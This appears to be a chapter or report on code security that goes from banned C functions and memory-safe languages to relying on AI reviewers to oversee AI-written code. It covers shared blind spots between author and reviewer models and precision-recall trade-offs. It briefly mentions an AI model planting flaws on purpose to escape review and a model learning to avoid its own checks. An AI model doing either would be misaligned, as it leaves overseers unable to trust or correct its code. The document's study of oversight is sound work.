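Some flaws come from functions that are hard to use safely. The C function `strcpy`, for example, copies text without checking that it will fit. The developers of Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, have put `strcpy` on a list of banned functions, and any file that includes the list and calls a function on it fails to compile. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check, because the compiler only has to recognise a name.

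The ban removes one way of making the mistake, which may be enough if nearly everyone makes it that way. A programmer can still make the same mistake by writing a loop to copy text, and the ban doesn't apply to outside libraries that Git's developers don't compile with the list.

C compilers can also warn about code that ignores a function's result, but this warning wouldn't have caught Yun's flaw. The driver kept the pointer to its new queue, as it had to, without checking whether it was NULL.

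Replacement functions for Linux drivers, such as Zhang's, are a weaker form of the same idea, because programmers can keep misusing the old function while it remains available.

### Memory-safe languages

A *memory-safe* language prevents whole classes of memory errors. In Rust, ordinary code can't use memory after releasing it, and a program stops if it tries to read past the end of an array. A Rust function that might have no result usually doesn't return NULL, but a type that requires the programmer to state what happens if there is no result. The programmer can choose to stop the program there, so a crash is still possible, but that choice is visible in the code and easy to search for.

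Rust lets programmers turn off some of these protections in blocks marked `unsafe`, and Rust programs often call libraries written in C. The compiler can also have bugs. Faisal describes a five-line program, written entirely in safe Rust, that reads memory after releasing it. Claude found the compiler bug that allows this during Anthropic's work on logic bugs, after it had been there for more than seven years. Fixing such a bug in the compiler removes it from every program that people rebuild with the fixed version, which is much easier than finding each affected program.

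A memory-safe language would address only some of the vulnerabilities in Li and colleagues' test. Of the 110 in C and C++, 60 were use-after-free bugs or null-pointer errors, which safe Rust prevents or turns into a deliberate stop of the program. The other 50 were memory leaks, which Rust makes rarer but doesn't rule out. The remaining 155 were in Java, which is already memory-safe. They included path traversal, command injection and cross-site scripting, which rewriting the code in Rust would not by itself have removed.

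### When another search is the better choice

Searching again usually takes the least work, and it's reasonable when a missed instance would do little harm or the code will soon be replaced. But each search covers only the code that exists when it is run.

Banning a function takes more work at first. For a macro like Yun's, someone has to switch all 197 calls to a safer version, which is about as much work as checking them by hand. The new version may also behave differently and introduce bugs. But once the developers delete the old macro, the compiler rejects any remaining or new call to it in the code it builds. If programmers keep misusing a function, banning it is probably a better use of a week than a third or fourth search.

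Rewriting a large program in another language is far more expensive, and few teams could rewrite something as big as the Linux kernel. Teams can instead write new components in a memory-safe language and replace old code, starting with the parts that handle data from untrusted sources.

Proofs make the most sense for small, stable code where a failure would be serious and the requirement is easy to state, such as a library that decodes images or encrypts messages. A proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact program, so a change to the source, or even a new compiler version, may mean redoing part of the proof. AI has made the first proof much easier to produce, but a team whose code changes every day also has to keep it up to date.

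Both approaches are hard to apply to missing permission checks. A program that lets any employee approve an invoice doesn't crash or misuse memory, and the code may look as its author intended. To prove that it is wrong, someone first has to write down who may approve invoices. A developer who forgot a page of the program when adding checks may also leave it out of the written policy.

A web framework can be designed to refuse every request unless the programmer has stated who may make it, so a page with a forgotten check won't work. But the programmer can still state the wrong rule, such as allowing any logged-in user when only managers should have access.

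One of the flaws a model found in Firefox was of this kind. The browser's main process would decode a wallpaper image sent by a less trusted process, which could have let an attacker exploit a bug in the image decoder. Each step worked as written, and the mistake was to trust the sender. A model can find this mistake by checking where the image comes from. Searching is still the main defence against flaws like these, and it leaves uncertainty about what was missed.

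## Relying on AI code search to oversee AI-written code

Uncertainty about whether a search found every instance of a flaw matters more as AI writes more of the code. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, a figure also reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing the code themselves. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

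At that rate, an engineer who needed ten minutes to read the new code in 2024 now needs seven and a half hours. Nobody can read that much every day, so the engineers need software to help them, and much of that software is also AI.

### Keeping up with the code

*Scalable oversight* means ways for people to supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, the company's Maja Trębacz says the goal is to make people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. If verification falls behind, people no longer have reliable control, a situation Trębacz calls the "oh no zone".

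OpenAI's work on this goes back at least to June 2024, when it presented CriticGPT, a model that helped people grade ChatGPT's code by pointing out mistakes in it. In an OpenAI post with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and didn't suit everyday use.

Most early AI reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's newer reviewer can open the rest of the repository and run code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

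This reviewer looks for anything wrong with a change. Finding every instance of one known flaw is a much narrower task, so it should be one of the easier kinds of oversight to get right.

### The argument for reliance

The case for relying on such a search rests on four premises:

1. AI models repeat recognisable flaws in the code they write.
2. People can state a known flaw as a rule.
3. An assistant can apply the rule everywhere in a program.
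4. People can check what the assistant reports.

If all four are true, people can oversee far more code than they can read. They find a flaw once, state the rule, and then read only the reports. Even then, the argument covers only flaws that somebody already knows about.

The evidence for these premises comes from accidental flaws and from errors that researchers planted as a test. A person or an AI model could also place a flaw deliberately so that it escapes review, and results on accidental flaws do not establish how well a search would find it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that their model is learning to avoid its own checks, but have no clean way to measure this directly.

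### How often models repeat a flaw

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 900 web applications of five kinds, such as online shops and blogs. For half of the tasks, each model received the same request in five wordings. The researchers scanned the results with CodeQL and Semgrep and recorded each finding as a pair of an application feature, such as login or file upload, and a flaw type.

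For any group of programs, they define recurrence as

recurrence = pairs found in more than one program / pairs found in at least one program.

If the scanners find ten different pairs in a group and four of them appear in two or more programs, recurrence is 40%. The table shows the range across the six models. The last row uses a slightly different measure, the share of pairs from one kind of application that also occur in another kind.

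| Programs compared | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with the same feature | 31% (Grok) | 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Five wordings of the same request | 12% (Grok) | 36% (Composer) |
| Applications of the same kind | 28% (Grok) | 46% (Composer) |
| One kind of application against all others | 42% (GPT-5.2) | 59% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Models do repeat flaws, but not every time. When a model wrote the same application five times, most of the flaws appeared in only one version (second row). If all flaws had the same chance of appearing in a given version, recurrence of 12% to 36% would mean a chance of roughly 6% to 18%. But some flaws probably appear almost every time and many others only rarely.

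Kordonsky and colleagues emphasize the last row most. On average, 54% of a model's pairs carried over to other kinds of application, while only 36% recurred within the same kind. They conclude that many of the flaws are general coding habits of the model. However, some of the difference between the two percentages comes from how they measured it. A pair from an online shop can be matched in any of the four other kinds of application, which together contain four times as many programs as the shops. This larger pool would produce more matches even if the kind of application made no difference.

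The scores may also understate how often a model repeats a flaw pattern. The same database mistake on a login page and a search page counts as two different pairs, although one rule would cover both.

Kordonsky and colleagues also used the scanners' findings as the ground truth, which is a more basic problem. In a random sample checked by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real, but the study didn't measure how many flaws the scanners missed. Scanners look for flaws with a recognisable form, which are also the easiest for a search to find. The study is therefore good evidence that models repeat such flaws, but it can't show what share of all their flaws have a recognisable form.

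In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 security-sensitive programming tasks and analysed the code with their company's tool rather than an ordinary scanner. The tool uses a solver to look for specific inputs that would cause harm. When reserving memory for a list, all seven models multiplied the number of items by the size of each item without checking that the result would fit in the computer's number format. If it doesn't fit, the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites a separate study in which model-written C code often left out overflow and bounds checks.

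It is less certain that each missing check is a real vulnerability. The solver's example for this pattern assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, which can hold the example's result. The seven models were also fairly weak even when the study came out. Still, the repeated omission supports the premise, because a reviewer could have looked for it in every program.

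### Turning a habit into a rule

The missing overflow check is easy to state as a rule: before reserving memory for a list, check that the total size fits. A rule like this greatly reduced Llama 4's false alarms in Wu and colleagues' test.

People who can write the rule down could also give it to the model that writes the code, but they would still have reason to check the code afterwards. On 50 of their tasks, Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practice and specifically to guard against integer overflow. The share of programs with a flaw fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory flaws hardly changed. Newer models probably follow such instructions better.

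A rule can be written only after someone has found the first instance of a flaw, but AI-written code makes each discovery more useful than it used to be. A flaw that a popular model tends to introduce may be in thousands of projects, not just in one programmer's work, and one good rule can be used to check all of them.

The reply works best for flaws that the model makes often. In Kordonsky and colleagues' study, about half to two-thirds of the pairs for a given feature appeared in only one program, so knowing one program's flaws would have revealed little about many of the others. The most common flaws also differed from model to model, so a team that switches models can't assume that its old rules cover the new model's most common flaws.

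Some flaws, such as missing permission checks, are hard to define. With AI-written code, the request to the model records what somebody wanted, which might help a reviewer find them. Trębacz and colleagues use such information to check code during training, but they note that a reviewer in everyday use often has to guess what the developer meant because requirements are incomplete and conventions change.

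### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

An assistant reviewing AI-written code may fail to apply a rule everywhere for the reasons given in previous sections, such as never opening a file. If the same model or a similar one wrote the code, whatever led that model to make a mistake may also lead the assistant to accept it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two models each get 90% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be right or wrong together on 82%. Researchers measure how far two models exceed this chance level with

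similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are actually right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the second model fails on 55% of the questions that the first gets wrong, although it fails on only 10% overall. If the second model reviewed the first model's code, it would miss more than half of the errors despite looking reliable in an ordinary test.

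Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option. They then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model to be correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

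Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models made more similar errors. This trend is worrying for oversight because people will be most tempted to rely on AI reviewers when the models are very capable. But both studies mainly used multiple-choice questions, and a model that leaves out a check when writing code may still notice the omission when asked about it.

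Blain and Noiseux asked five models for a security review of 89 pieces of the models' own code, each with a flaw that a solver had confirmed. The models flagged 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports a higher recall, 92%, for two small open models reviewing their own code. CodeQL, by contrast, flagged none of the 90 solver-confirmed flaws that Blain and Noiseux gave it, so a conventional tool can miss flaws that a model finds.

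These recall figures are hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since a model may call most code vulnerable, as Llama 4 did when it had no rule. Blain and Noiseux gave the models only flawed code, so they couldn't measure false alarms.

### Tests of self-review and cross-review

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted both the errors a reviewer fixed and those it introduced. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version.

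| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own errors, so a reviewer can be useful even when it shares the author's training. Claude did somewhat better on the same solutions. Neither reviewer fixed more than three of Claude's ten errors, perhaps because the problems Claude got wrong were hard. Ten errors are too few to support a firm conclusion, and these were wrong answers to puzzles, not security flaws.

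The experiment also shows that using a different model as the reviewer isn't always an improvement. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke four times as many as it fixed. A reviewer that only reports problems can't break anything directly, but its false alarms would still take up people's time.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Using a second model clearly helped, but the two models would have found about 96 errors if they had missed errors independently.

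Some of the gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. The evidence is also weak because Song couldn't check Claude's reviews against the original output, and the automatic scoring could credit a review that named the right line without identifying the error.

People also make overlapping errors. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by people often failed on the same inputs. It reports that programs by different coding agents also had overlapping failures, although combining several programs still improved reliability on average. A second reviewer is therefore still worth having,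 even though shared errors limit how much it can help.

When the same model writes and reviews code, starting a new conversation for the review is an easy way to avoid some of the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software bugs and then rate whether each fix was correct. The chance that a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one was 99% when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 92% when it did so later in the same conversation, and 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The ratings got worse mainly because the models rated faulty fixes too highly. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias came from how the conversation was set up.

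A team should therefore start each review in a new session, preferably with a second model at least as capable as the model that wrote the code. In Echo's comparison, three models had few findings in common, which also suggests that a second model is worth the cost. If an ordinary program lists the places to check, as in BugStone, the first model's blind spots can't determine which code the reviewer sees, although they may still affect the reviewer's judgement.

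### Why OpenAI's reviewer leaves some flaws out

The last premise is that people can check the reports, which depends on how many there are and how many are wrong. Models raise many false alarms in code review, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that they often judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements.

OpenAI's answer is to make fewer reports. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want each finding to have a high expected benefit, which they define as

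*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This implies a cutoff. If *S* is the cost saved by a correct report, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional cost of a false alarm, a report is worth making only if its chance of being correct is above

(*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose a correct report saves an hour of later repair work, checking a report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A report is then worth making only if its chance of being correct is above 15/65, or about 23%. If a program has 1,000 suspicious places, each with a 10% chance of being a true instance, the reviewer should report none of them, even though about 100 are real. Reporting nothing suits a developer who wants to finish a change quickly, but it would badly mislead someone who took it to mean that the program had no instances.

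Missing an instance does far more harm to a defender who needs to find them all. If a miss loses them 100 hours instead of one, the cutoff for reporting falls to about 0.25%, and the reviewer should report all 1,000 places. The same model can serve both purposes, since OpenAI can instruct it to report only the most critical issues or to share as many findings as possible. During training, OpenAI also uses checks that favour catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms. A team that wants a complete search shouldn't rely on the everyday setting.

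OpenAI's published results on its AI code reviewer mostly show whether developers find its comments useful. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside *pull requests* (proposed code changes) a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code.

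None of these figures measures recall. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on a set of known bugs, and their reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on Codex's code when they gave it less time to reason. One possible explanation is that Codex and the reviewer shared errors, since both were the same underlying model. Another is that the bugs in Codex's code were harder to find. The researchers say the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on both kinds of code, judging by how often its comments identify something worth fixing.

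The test probably overstates recall because an earlier review model found all of the known bugs, which people then confirmed. Bugs that OpenAI's review models consistently miss would therefore not be in the test.

To learn more about those bugs, people would have to read a random sample of the code that received no comment. This has the same limits as sampling the candidates that a search rejects. If the reviewer passes 64,000 changes in a day and people find no serious flaw in a random sample of 300, more than 600 of the 64,000 could still have one.

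### What people do after a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee. For example, if a careful person finds 60% of the flaws in a change, an AI reviewer finds 70%, and their misses are independent, together they find 88%. If people read less carefully after a clean review and find only 20% themselves, the total falls to 76%. If they stop reading and the AI reviewer finds only half of the flaws, the team finds fewer than a careful person would without AI.

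The best argument for relying on AI code search is that a careful person often isn't available. An engineer who spends as much time reading code as in 2024, but faces 45 times as much of it, can read about 2%. Even if they notice 60% of the flaws in what they read, they find little more than 1% of all the flaws. An AI reviewer that finds half of them does far better, despite its blind spots. A proof could replace some of this review, but only where someone has stated what the code must do.

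The limited evidence from practice also favours using the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, though they give no figures and only noticed bugs would be counted. When AI does most of the reading, people can probably do more good by checking a sample of the code it passed than by rereading code it flagged. They should also read the parts where a missed flaw would do the most damage.
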